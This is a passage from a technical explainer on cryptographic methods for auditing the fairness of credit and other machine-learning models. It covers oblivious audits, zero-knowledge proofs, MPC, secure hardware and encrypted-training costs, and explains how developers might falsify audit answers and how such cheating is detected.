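3. The compliance team picks a random subset of the candidates and retrieves the decisions for those records without revealing which ones it chose.
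4. It calculates the demographic parity gap in the subset. The developer passes if the gap is within an agreed tolerance.

The third step uses private information retrieval (PIR). Suppose the table holds four decisions, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the compliance team wants the second. The team encrypts each number in the list 0, 1, 0, 0 and sends the encrypted list to the developer. The developer multiplies each encrypted number by the decision in the same position and adds the products, which gives an encryption of the second decision, 0. Because the list is encrypted, the developer cannot tell which decision the team wanted. Additively homomorphic encryption is enough because the developer can read its own table and so never has to multiply two encrypted numbers together.

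Godinot and colleagues use VeriSimplePIR, a version that also lets the compliance team check that the answers come from the committed table. One retrieval from a table large enough for about a million yes-or-no decisions takes about a millisecond. The table is a grid, and each reply contains an encrypted column of it, so the compliance team could decrypt the other decisions in that column, although Godinot and colleagues state that it learns only the decisions it asks for.

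The developer has to read the candidates' features to run its model, so the protocol does not suit a lender whose developer is not allowed to see the records. It would suit, for example, a vendor testing its model on fictitious applicants.

### Catching altered answers with control records

To check that the table contains the model's real decisions, which hiding the subset does not show, the compliance team needs control records. These are records whose real decisions the team already knows, perhaps because it submitted them through the public service as an ordinary customer. The team includes them among the records it retrieves, and a mismatch between a retrieved decision and the known one shows that the developer did not supply the model's real decisions.

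Suppose the developer alters $m$ of $n$ answers and the compliance team has $k$ control records. The chance of catching the developer is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{q\,m}{n}\right)^k$$

where $q$ is the probability that the developer fails to recognise a control record. Godinot and colleagues set it at 0.8 in their main example.

In an ordinary audit, the developer knows exactly which records count. With 200 women and 200 men, changing one woman's decision moves the women's approval rate by half a percentage point. If the gap exceeds the tolerance by one percentage point, the developer can pass by changing two women's decisions. With five control records, the compliance team would catch this about 2% of the time. With 40 women and 360 men, changing one woman's decision would be enough to pass.

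The smallest share of answers a developer must alter is the part of the gap it wants to hide multiplied by the smaller group's share of the records. To hide a 20-point gap between equal groups, it must alter 10% of the answers. Twenty control records that it cannot recognise would catch this 88% of the time. Hiding one point requires altering only 0.5% of the answers. At 80% effectiveness, the compliance team would need 575 control records for a 90% chance of catching that, which is more than the 400 records in the audit.

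### What the theorem proves

Now suppose the compliance team draws its 400 records from 2,000 candidates, again with equal numbers of women and men. Godinot and colleagues give this number of changes for a developer that wants to pass with probability $1 - \delta$:

$$m = \left(|d| - \varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{n_{\min}}}\right) N_{\min}$$

Here $d$ is the gap in the candidate set and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. The smaller group has $N_{\min}$ members among the candidates and $n_{\min}$ in the hidden subset. The square root is a safety margin, because the gap in a random subset may be larger than the gap among all the candidates.

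For a 95% chance of passing, the margin is about 0.209. Adding the excess gap of 0.01 and multiplying by 1,000 gives 220 changes after rounding up. With five control records, the compliance team would detect that many changes about 37% of the time, compared with 2% in the ordinary audit.

The abstract says that a developer hiding unfairness "must falsify a significantly larger number of responses". The theorem shows only that 220 changes are enough to pass with 95% probability, not that the developer needs that many. The margin comes from a worst-case inequality, and a developer could risk making far fewer changes.

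Ten changes are enough to bring the gap among the candidates down to the tolerance. The gap in the hidden subset is then about equally likely to fall above or below the tolerance, so the developer has a roughly even chance of passing. Ten out of 2,000 is the same share as two out of 400, so the control records would again catch the developer only 2% of the time.

An ordinary calculation of sampling error gives a more realistic figure for a cautious developer. With approval rates around 40%, about 80 changes would give the developer a 95% chance of passing, and a check using five control records would detect them about 15% of the time.

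The figure of 220 also requires a tolerance above 0.21, because the developer has to bring the gap 0.21 below the tolerance. With a smaller tolerance, the gap would have to be below zero. Few auditors would accept a gap of 21 percentage points.

### Credit, COMPAS and HateDay

Godinot and colleagues tested the protocol on data about credit-card customers, the COMPAS criminal-justice data, and HateDay, a collection of tweets labelled for hate speech. They assumed that the developer wants to hide half of its gap and, in the oblivious audit, to pass with 80% probability. The hidden subset contains half of the candidates. These are their results with 50 control records:

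| Data and attribute | Gap (points) | Changes, ordinary audit | Changes, oblivious audit | Caught, ordinary audit | Caught, oblivious audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, gender | 2.8 | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Credit, education | 4.4 | 27 | 107 | 15% | 27% |
| Credit, marriage | 0.9 | 14 | 56 | 8% | 15% |
| Credit, age | 2.7 | 34 | 134 | 18% | 33% |
| COMPAS, gender | 14.8 | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
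| COMPAS, race | 16.4 | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| HateDay, language | 0.8 | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The oblivious audit catches the developer more often in every row, and almost twice as often in the credit and HateDay rows. This result depends on the assumption that the developer removes the entire gap instead of half, which the calculation makes because the formula would require a gap below zero in all seven cases. The developer then has to alter twice the share of answers, which accounts for the higher detection rates.

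A sensible developer would make fewer changes. For race in COMPAS, about 94 changes, compared with 156 in the table, would give it an 80% chance of passing. The 50 control records would then catch the developer about 75% of the time, only slightly better than the ordinary audit's 68%.

Hiding the subset helps because the developer cannot be sure of passing unless it overcorrects. The smaller the subset, the more it has to overcorrect, but a small subset also makes the audit less reliable for honest developers. In the example with 400 hidden records, if the tolerance were 5 points, a developer with no gap among the candidates would still fail about a quarter of the time.

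Godinot and colleagues recommend large, representative candidate sets with enough people from each group. They present the protocol as a proof of concept and acknowledge that a developer can still alter its answers across the candidate set.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of fairness

A zero-knowledge proof can replace control records with a mathematical guarantee. The developer first publishes a commitment to its model, which is a code calculated from the model's weights and a random number. The code reveals nothing about the weights, and the developer could not find another model that matches it. The developer then proves that the committed model's gap on a given set of records is below the tolerance. The compliance team can check the proof without seeing the weights.

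*ZK-SR117* (2026) shows that this works on real lending data, using 32,768 US mortgage applications from 2022, divided into 32 batches with a proof for each. The combined demographic parity gap was within 0.0029 of the true value for held-out data. The paper also proposes, but does not evaluate, a way of sampling records that would stop a bank from choosing favourable ones.

Such a proof covers only the records in the audit. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a developer who knows those records in advance can train a model that has almost no gap on them and a gap of nearly 100 points on new people. They reviewed nine schemes for certifying properties such as accuracy or fairness and found six at least partly vulnerable. They do not dispute the cryptography, but even a valid proof is weak evidence of how the model treats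 new people if the developer knew the audit records in advance.

Four of the schemes concern fairness, and they rely on different things. Confidential-PROFITT proves that a decision tree is fair on training data that the developer chooses, so it depends on the developer committing to the real data. In OATH, the compliance team receives commitments to customers' actual queries and the model's answers, and can later demand proofs about them. This assumes that none of the parties collude. FairProof gives each customer a certificate that the model treats similar people similarly, but it offers no assurance before deployment and does not measure gaps between groups. In P2NIA, the developer supplies synthetic records and the model's decisions on them, but no cryptographic proof, so the compliance team has to trust those decisions.

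To solve this, Luck and colleagues have the developer commit to its model before the compliance team draws fresh records, and prove the result only afterwards. For a test of accuracy, 10,000 fresh records keep the chance of a wrong verdict below 0.1%, if the auditor accepts that the true error rate may be up to 4 percentage points above the limit. A gap between groups is harder to measure precisely because each group supplies only some of the records. With 5,000 people from each of two groups, Godinot and colleagues' inequality guarantees only that the measured gap is within 5.8 percentage points of the true gap, at the same level of confidence.

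The compliance team needs fresh test records for each audit because it cannot reuse records the developer has seen. Encrypting the records would let the team reuse them, since the developer would never read them, but ordinary homomorphic encryption doesn't prove that the developer tested the model it uses.

### Joint computations that expose cheating

*VerifyML* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes a two-party computation that tests a neural network while hiding the records from the developer and the weights from the compliance team. It uses homomorphic encryption for the weighted sums and garbled circuits for the nonlinear steps. A garbled circuit is a scrambled program that one party prepares and the other runs without seeing the values inside. The compliance team obtains the predictions and calculates the gap in error rates itself.

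The computation includes a check for changes the developer makes to intermediate values. Each side holds a random-looking share of every intermediate value, and also a share of that value multiplied by a secret number that the compliance team chose. Suppose a value is 40 and the secret number is 7, so the product is 280. If the developer adds 5 to its share of the value, it has to add 35 to its share of the product to keep the two consistent. It doesn't know the secret number, so it would have to guess, and the real system has so many possible secret numbers that a guess is very unlikely to succeed.

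This catches a developer that departs from the protocol. But no joint computation can stop a party from supplying a false input, so the developer could follow every step using a fair model that it never deploys. VerifyML also assumes that the compliance team follows the protocol.

*Fairness as a Service* is a different design that lets anyone check the arithmetic. In *Verifiable Fairness* (Toreini, Mehrnezhad and Van Moorsel, 2023), the developer publishes one encrypted entry per person. Each entry stands for one of eight combinations of group, true outcome and prediction, and comes with a zero-knowledge proof that it does. Each entry also contains a random mask, and the masks cancel when someone combines all the entries.

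The combined value contains a separate count for each combination. In a simplified version with fewer than 100 people, the first three combinations could have the values 1, 100 and 10,000. A combined value of 51,207 would then mean 7 people with the first, 12 with the second and 5 with the third. Anyone can calculate the approval rates from the eight counts. The printed formulas divide by the total number of people instead of the size of each group, so they would show a difference between groups of unequal size even if their approval rates were the same. A reader can use the counts to correct this.

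The proofs do not show that the entries are true. A developer could record a refusal as an approval, and every proof would still be valid. Toreini and colleagues assume that the developer reports honestly, reasoning that a company volunteering for a fairness audit has little incentive to cheat. That assumption seems optimistic if customers or regulators expect the company to pass.

Companies that already train or run models through MPC can use Arc, which Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024) present in *Holding Secrets Accountable*. Arc gives each customer a short cryptographic receipt that links the training data, the model, the customer's record and the prediction. If a refused applicant asked for an audit a year later, the companies would have to supply the original data and model, because anything else would not match the receipt. Arc also identifies a party that disrupts the audit, but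 it requires at least one computing party to be honest.

### Secure hardware and verifiable FHE

Secure hardware can use remote attestation to show which program ran. The chip calculates a hash, a short fingerprint, of the code loaded into its isolated area and signs the hash with a key that never leaves the chip. In Park and colleagues' system, the regulator runs the fairness test in one isolated area and the developer runs the model in another, and each side checks the other's fingerprint.

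*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) extends this to the model's later use. The hardware publishes a signed statement that links the fingerprints of the model, the test program and the test data to the result. When the developer deploys a model, the hardware compares the model's fingerprint with the published one and runs the model only if the two match. Each user can get a signed statement that their answer came from the audited model.

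Because of memory limits, the prototype tested a compressed version of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The system lets a developer deploy the full model after an audit of the compressed one, with a signed statement that the compressed model was made from the full one. On a general knowledge test, the compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly in the isolated area, and the full model answered 58.9% correctly on a graphics processor. Two versions that differ this much could also have different gaps between groups, so a fairness audit should test the version that makes the decisions.

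All this depends on trusting the hardware vendor and the chip. Researchers have repeatedly found side channels, which leak information through physical traces such as timing, and Park and colleagues don't analyze such attacks. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on hardware from several vendors. This makes it harder to fake a result, but a single compromised chip could then reveal the model and the test data.

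In verifiable FHE, the developer returns each encrypted answer with a proof that it applied the agreed function to the ciphertexts it received. This would nearly close the gap in the encrypted-test-records arrangement, because the compliance team could test a committed model on records that the developer cannot read. Godinot and colleagues point out that the two sides would also no longer need a shared candidate set. They consider verifiable FHE too restrictive for now, because encrypted inference is already slow and often requires changes to the model, and the proof would slow it further.

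| Safeguard | What it establishes | What the compliance team must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious audit | The answers come from a table that the developer fixed in advance | That the table holds the deployed model's decisions, apart from what control records reveal |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed model meets the condition on these records | That the records are new to the developer and represent real applicants |
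| VerifyML | The developer followed the protocol with the model it supplied | That the developer deploys that model |
| Fairness as a Service | The published counts match the encrypted entries | Everything the developer reported about each person |
| Arc | A later audit uses the original data and model | At least one computing party, and the accuracy of the original data |
| Secure hardware | A known program tested a model with a known fingerprint | The hardware vendor, and the chip's resistance to attack |
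| Verifiable FHE | The developer applied the agreed function to the ciphertexts | That the agreed function is the deployed model |

### Tying the audited model to the deployed one

A commitment links the audited model to the one in use only if someone uses the commitment again after the audit. Luck and colleagues describe an insurer that publishes a commitment to its certified model. With each decision, the insurer sends the customer a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produced it from the customer's data. If the insurer switched models, it could no longer produce valid proofs.

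Proving every decision may take too much computation. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe a system in which the developer records all its decisions in a chain of hashes, so that it cannot change them later, and proves only a random sample.

Within one company, the compliance team may not need any of this. In *CryptoCredit*, the team holds the accepted model in readable form, so it can rerun a random sample of the lender's past applications through its own copy and compare the decisions. If the deployed model gave different results from the accepted one for 1% of applicants, a sample of 300 would include at least one mismatch 95% of the time. The team has to get the sample from the lender's own records or from customers, since a developer that prepared it could leave out the mismatches.

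Any of these checks must cover the whole decision process as well as the model's weights. A lender could keep the committed weights but raise the cut-off from 70% to 80% after the audit, or change how it fills in missing incomes, and either change could widen the gap between groups. The commitment should therefore include the cut-off and the program that prepares the data. If staff can override the model, the compliance team also has to compare the final decisions with the model's. Each retrained model needs a new commitment and a new audit.

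## Estimating the cost and choosing between encryption and its alternatives

Proofs and control records add work to an audit that encryption has already slowed. In encrypted training, the ciphertext refresh takes most of the computing time.

De Castro and colleagues trained one logistic regression on the encrypted Adult data in about 45 minutes, using a rented server with eight processor cores and 32 GB of memory. Refreshes took about 42 of those minutes, leaving only about three for the training itself.

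### A formula for the computing time

In each round of the protocol, the developer trains one candidate model and one more for each protected attribute. With $R$ rounds, $p$ protected attributes and $t$ minutes per model, the total is

$$T = R \times (1 + p) \times t$$

An audit with three attributes and three rounds needs 3 × 4 = 12 models. At 45 minutes each, they take nine hours. Without the refreshes, all 12 would take 36 minutes in total.

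The number of models depends on both the number of rounds and the test for proxies. The KHB correction for logistic regression needs two comparison models per attribute instead of one, while the search Yeom and colleagues propose for linear models needs no comparison models.

| Audit with three protected attributes | Models | Time with refreshes | Time without refreshes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rounds, no comparison models | 3 | 2 h 15 min | 9 min |
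| Three rounds, as in *CryptoCredit* | 12 | 9 h | 36 min |
| Three rounds, with the KHB correction | 21 | 15 h 45 min | 1 h 3 min |
| 20 permitted features, one removed per round | 84 | 63 h | 4 h 12 min |

The developer can train the four models in a round on four servers at once, which cuts the nine hours to two and a quarter. It cannot run the rounds in parallel, because each round depends on which features the compliance team removed in the previous one. If the team takes a day to review each set of models, the reviews will take longer than the computation.

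The formula leaves out encrypting and sending the data, calculating standard errors, and the work of the people involved.

### Letting the compliance team do the refreshes

In an interactive refresh, the compliance team decrypts and re-encrypts exhausted ciphertexts for the developer. De Castro and colleagues expected this to save almost all of the 42 minutes, but they did not time it, and it also has drawbacks.

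Ciphertext sizes give a rough estimate of network traffic. In *FIDESlib*, Agulló-Domingo, Vera-López and colleagues (2025) trained a logistic regression on 45,000 encrypted loan records. At their settings, a ciphertext takes up about 1 MB, plus about 1 MB for each level it has left. The loan records would take up about 9 MB unencrypted and about 1.2 GB as fresh ciphertexts.

Their program refreshes one ciphertext after every training step. Suppose each model takes 200 steps, as at the Korea Credit Bureau, and the compliance team returns ciphertexts with nine usable levels. Twelve models then need 2,400 exchanges of about 11.5 MB each, or 28 GB in all. Over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, the transfers alone take 37 minutes, about as long as the training itself, which takes 36 minutes. Over a gigabit office network, the transfers take less than four minutes.

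The compliance team also has to encrypt and decrypt thousands of large ciphertexts. *ABC-FHE* (2025), a chip design for speeding up this work, describes the key holder's side as a bottleneck at the large settings that refreshes require. The protocol has the developer do the training partly because the compliance team has little computing power, so this bottleneck weakens the case for the shortcut.

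An interactive system can use smaller encryption parameters, however. In Agulló-Domingo and colleagues' main tests, a ciphertext starts with 29 levels and has nine left after a refresh, so about 20 levels are needed only for the refresh. A system that never refreshes under encryption can drop those levels, which makes the ciphertexts smaller and every other operation faster.

The compliance team's server also must keep the secret key loaded until training ends, and if the server fails, training stops. In the ordinary protocol, the team needs the key only when a round's models come back and can keep it on a disconnected machine in between.

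### Graphics processors since 2020

Graphics processors have made encrypted regression much faster. Agulló-Domingo and colleagues timed a training step on a batch of 1,024 loans, with and without the refresh that follows it.

| Hardware | Step alone | Step and refresh | 200 steps with refreshes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-core processor, standard program on one thread | 1.56 s | 16.2 s | 54 min |
| The same processor, optimised program on 24 threads | 0.45 s | 7.2 s | 24 min |
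| RTX 4090, a graphics card sold mainly for games | 0.023 s | 0.169 s | 34 s |

At 34 seconds a model, the twelve-model audit takes about seven minutes instead of nine hours. The comparison is rough because the loan data have 25 columns and the Adult data have 87. The program pads the columns to the next power of two, so 25 become 32 and a ciphertext with 32,768 slots holds 1,024 records. With 87 columns padded to 128, it would hold only 256. Padding can also make a comparison model take longer than the candidate. If the candidate has exactly 32 columns, a comparison model that adds age has 33, which the program would pad to 64.

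Refreshes still account for 86% of the time on the graphics card, compared with 93% in *CryptoCredit*, but each one now takes only about 0.15 seconds. Sending a ciphertext to the compliance team and back over a gigabit network takes about 0.09 seconds, not counting encryption or decryption. A developer with a good graphics card therefore gains little from the interactive shortcut.

Packing more numbers into each ciphertext can reduce the number of refreshes. On the same card, refreshing 64 numbers takes 73.5 milliseconds (ms) and refreshing 32,768 takes 146 ms, so refreshing a nearly empty ciphertext wastes most of the computation. *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing* (Mihara, 2026) gathers the model's weights into a few full ciphertexts before refreshing them. A developer could likewise pack together the coefficients of the four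 models in a round. If one refresh served all four, a step for the whole round would take about 0.24 seconds instead of 0.68, plus the time to pack and unpack the coefficients.

Mihara timed the training of a neural network under encryption, using a network with fewer than 7,000 weights that classifies images of handwritten digits. On an RTX 4090, 100 training updates took 293 seconds, compared with almost four hours for Mihara's own program on an ordinary processor. Ten passes over 4,800 images took 49 minutes. The trained network classified 90.35% of test images correctly, compared with 90.41% for a network trained the same way without encryption. These figures come from one set of starting weights, so another run could differ slightly.

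Twelve such networks would take about ten hours, but an audit would not need twelve, because the test that compares coefficients works only for regression. The compliance team would need another way to find proxies in a neural network.

### Why published refresh times differ so much

The choice of software can affect speed more than the choice of hardware. *Felid* (2026), a system for adapting language models on encrypted data, compares two libraries at the same settings. The commercial library HEaaN refreshes a ciphertext in 60 ms on an RTX 4090, while the open-source PhantomFHE takes 476 ms on an H200, a far more expensive data-centre processor.

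Dedicated chips could be faster still. *WHET* (2026) presents a chip design that would refresh a ciphertext in 0.915 ms. The design would be 12 to 15 times as fast as Theodosian, an FHE system that runs on the B200, a data-centre graphics processor.

| Source | Hardware | One refresh |
|---|---|---|
| Agulló-Domingo and colleagues | 12-core processor, 24 threads | 12,185 ms |
| *Felid* | H200, PhantomFHE library | 476 ms |
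| Mihara | RTX 4090 | 473 ms |
| Agulló-Domingo and colleagues | RTX 4090 | 146 ms |
| *Felid* | RTX 4090, HEaaN library | 60 ms |
| *WHET* | Dedicated chip design | 0.915 ms |

The settings vary between rows, and so can the security level. Mihara found that the published code of ReBoot, an earlier system for training neural networks under encryption, falls short of the usual security threshold. A lender that compares products should ask for the security level, how many values each refresh handles and how many levels are left afterwards. *TUTTI* (2026) reports refreshes in under 3 ms on an ordinary processor. If a lender can get that speed with full ciphertexts, it will not need a graphics card.

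Intel demonstrated Heracles, a chip dedicated to fully homomorphic encryption, in early 2026. The Stack's *Is fully homomorphic encryption, cryptography's holy grail, inching closer to mainstream use* reports that it is about 5,000 times as fast as Intel's best ordinary processors. In the demonstration, the chip looked up an encrypted ballot in 14 microseconds, but that is weak evidence of how quickly it could train a credit model. Itdaily's *Intel Heracles chip keeps your secrets* calls the chip a proof of concept because few companies yet have encrypted workloads for it to speed up. An audit planned for 2027 should assume it will run on graphics processors.

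Memory can be a tighter limit than speed. Mihara had to load some of the evaluation keys in shortened form to fit training into the RTX 4090's 24 GB. *Beyond Latency* (2026) compares FHE with MPC on graphics processors. Some layers of the larger models did not fit on one processor, so the running times for those models are estimates.

### What MPC costs

MPC needs no ciphertext refreshes and can compare two hidden numbers exactly, which suits decision trees and neural networks. However, the parties have to exchange data throughout the computation.

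Auditing a small model takes little computing time. The MPC protocol of Kilbertus and colleagues certified a logistic regression in under a second on a laptop. *A Pragmatic Comparison of Cryptographic Computation Technologies for Machine Learning* (2026) gives a reason to choose MPC for trees. Under FHE, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, took between five and more than 20 seconds to evaluate, and the time grew with the number of trees.

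Microsoft's open-source MPC framework, *EzPC*, has been used to test a much larger model, a neural network with seven million weights that researchers at Stanford built to detect lung diseases in chest X-rays. The test used 500 labelled X-rays held by CARING, an Indian research centre, and neither side showed the other its model or images. Each image took 15 minutes on two ordinary cloud machines, about 3,000 times as long as a test without protection. The full test took five days and cost less than $100.

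At the same price, testing 10,000 loan applicants on a model of that size would cost up to $2,000. It would take 104 days on one pair of machines. The records are independent, so 104 pairs could finish in one day. Credit models are usually far smaller than this network, so testing them should cost less.

The trial measured accuracy, but a fairness audit could use the same predictions. MPC could also combine them with hidden group labels and reveal only the gap between groups, so the compliance team would never receive individual scores that it could use to reconstruct the model. However, MPC requires both sides to keep their machines running for the whole computation. With FHE, the compliance team can send its ciphertexts, disconnect, and collect the result days later.

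### What secure hardware costs

Secure hardware computes on readable numbers, so it avoids most of the slowdown. The advertising company Criteo estimated that reporting on an advertising campaign would cost about 0.004% of the campaign's budget with secure hardware and 0.2% with an MPC protocol, or 50 times as much. Advertising reports are mostly sums and counts, like the group totals in an audit, but the ratio could be quite different for a neural network.

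The saving is greatest for language models. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a system for a public agency that scores research proposals with a language model and wants to keep its scoring rules secret. Bicakci rules out FHE and MPC for the scoring, calling FHE too slow by several orders of magnitude. The paper suggests using them only for smaller steps, such as combining scores. A lender could divide an audit the same way. The language model would score applicants inside secure hardware, and the two teams would then use additive encryption to total the decisions by group.

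In return, the lender has to trust the chip and its maker. Attestation also does not certify that the model's decisions were good, as Bicakci stresses.

OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* argues that the open question with secure hardware is whether organisations with different ideas about confidentiality can agree on a computation and enforce that agreement. An encrypted audit needs the same agreement, and negotiating it may take longer than any of the running times above.

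### Staff time

Computing for the X-ray trial cost less than one day of an engineer's pay, but staff time can cost far more. Osoba and colleagues found that testing and debugging were the hardest part of building LinkedIn's system. If an ordinary audit program takes an engineer two weeks to test, an encrypted two-party program would take at least 20 weeks, assuming the same tenfold increase as at LinkedIn.

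Many faults appeared only when the two sides' programs ran together. One side might read a file before the other had finished writing it, or the two might use different number formats. The engineers had to test the protocol end to end and check that encrypted totals decrypted correctly and that the random masks cancelled exactly.

The computation was easier to manage because the 1,000 resamples can run in parallel and the teams exchange files through shared storage, without needing a live connection.

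Ready-made tools reduce some of this work. Microsoft designed EzPC to translate models from standard machine-learning formats into MPC protocols, so users need no cryptographic expertise. Encryption can also save lawyers' time. According to Microsoft, a hospital and an AI vendor that want to test a model without encryption often spend several months drafting agreements about who may see what. Two teams at one lender have no such negotiations to avoid, so they would pay for the extra testing and save little.

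The cost of building the system is also easier to justify for a company that will use it often. LinkedIn can use one system for many products. A lender with one credit model and an annual audit would need months of engineering to replace a regression that it could run on an isolated machine.

### Choosing a method

The first decision is whether the audit needs to train a model or look inside one. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, then tested how accurately an auditor's neural network could estimate each one's demographic parity gap. More queries and a larger auditing network helped more than access to the classifier's internal values. The classifiers had only five inputs, so the result may not hold for large models, but it suggests that a compliance team that only wants to measure a gap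 should spend money on more records before paying for encrypted access to the model.

Additive encryption is then usually enough, because one side can read the decisions and the other can read the groups. FHE is worth the extra computation when the side that computes isn't allowed to read either input, or when the compliance team wants a model trained on records that the developer must not see. For catching a developer who falsifies answers, however, Goyal and colleagues found that access to the model's internals matters most.

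The table assumes that the compliance team has already ruled out running the audit itself on readable data, which is cheaper than everything below.

| Model and task | Parties | Who must stay online | Whom the parties must trust | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any model whose developer can score the records itself; only group totals needed | Two | Nobody; the teams can exchange files | The developer, to supply true decisions and report true totals | Additive encryption |
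| Linear or logistic regression, trained on hidden records, with a graphics processor | Two | Nobody; the compliance team returns between rounds | The developer, to train as agreed | FHE with encrypted refreshes |
| The same, without a graphics processor | Two | The compliance team, throughout training | The developer, to train as agreed; the compliance team, with partly trained models | FHE with interactive refreshes |
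| Finished regression or small neural network, tested on hidden records | Two | Nobody | The developer, to run the real model; the compliance team, not to reconstruct it | FHE |
| Finished tree, forest or mid-sized neural network, with model and records both hidden | Two or more | Everyone | Each party, to supply true inputs; in many protocols, enough parties not to collude | MPC |
| Regression or group statistics on data from several owners, none of whom may hold the whole key | Three or more | Enough key holders, when the result is ready | Enough key holders not to collude | FHE with a shared key |
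| Large neural network or language model | Any number | The machine with the secure chip | The chip's maker | Secure hardware, with additive encryption for group totals if needed |
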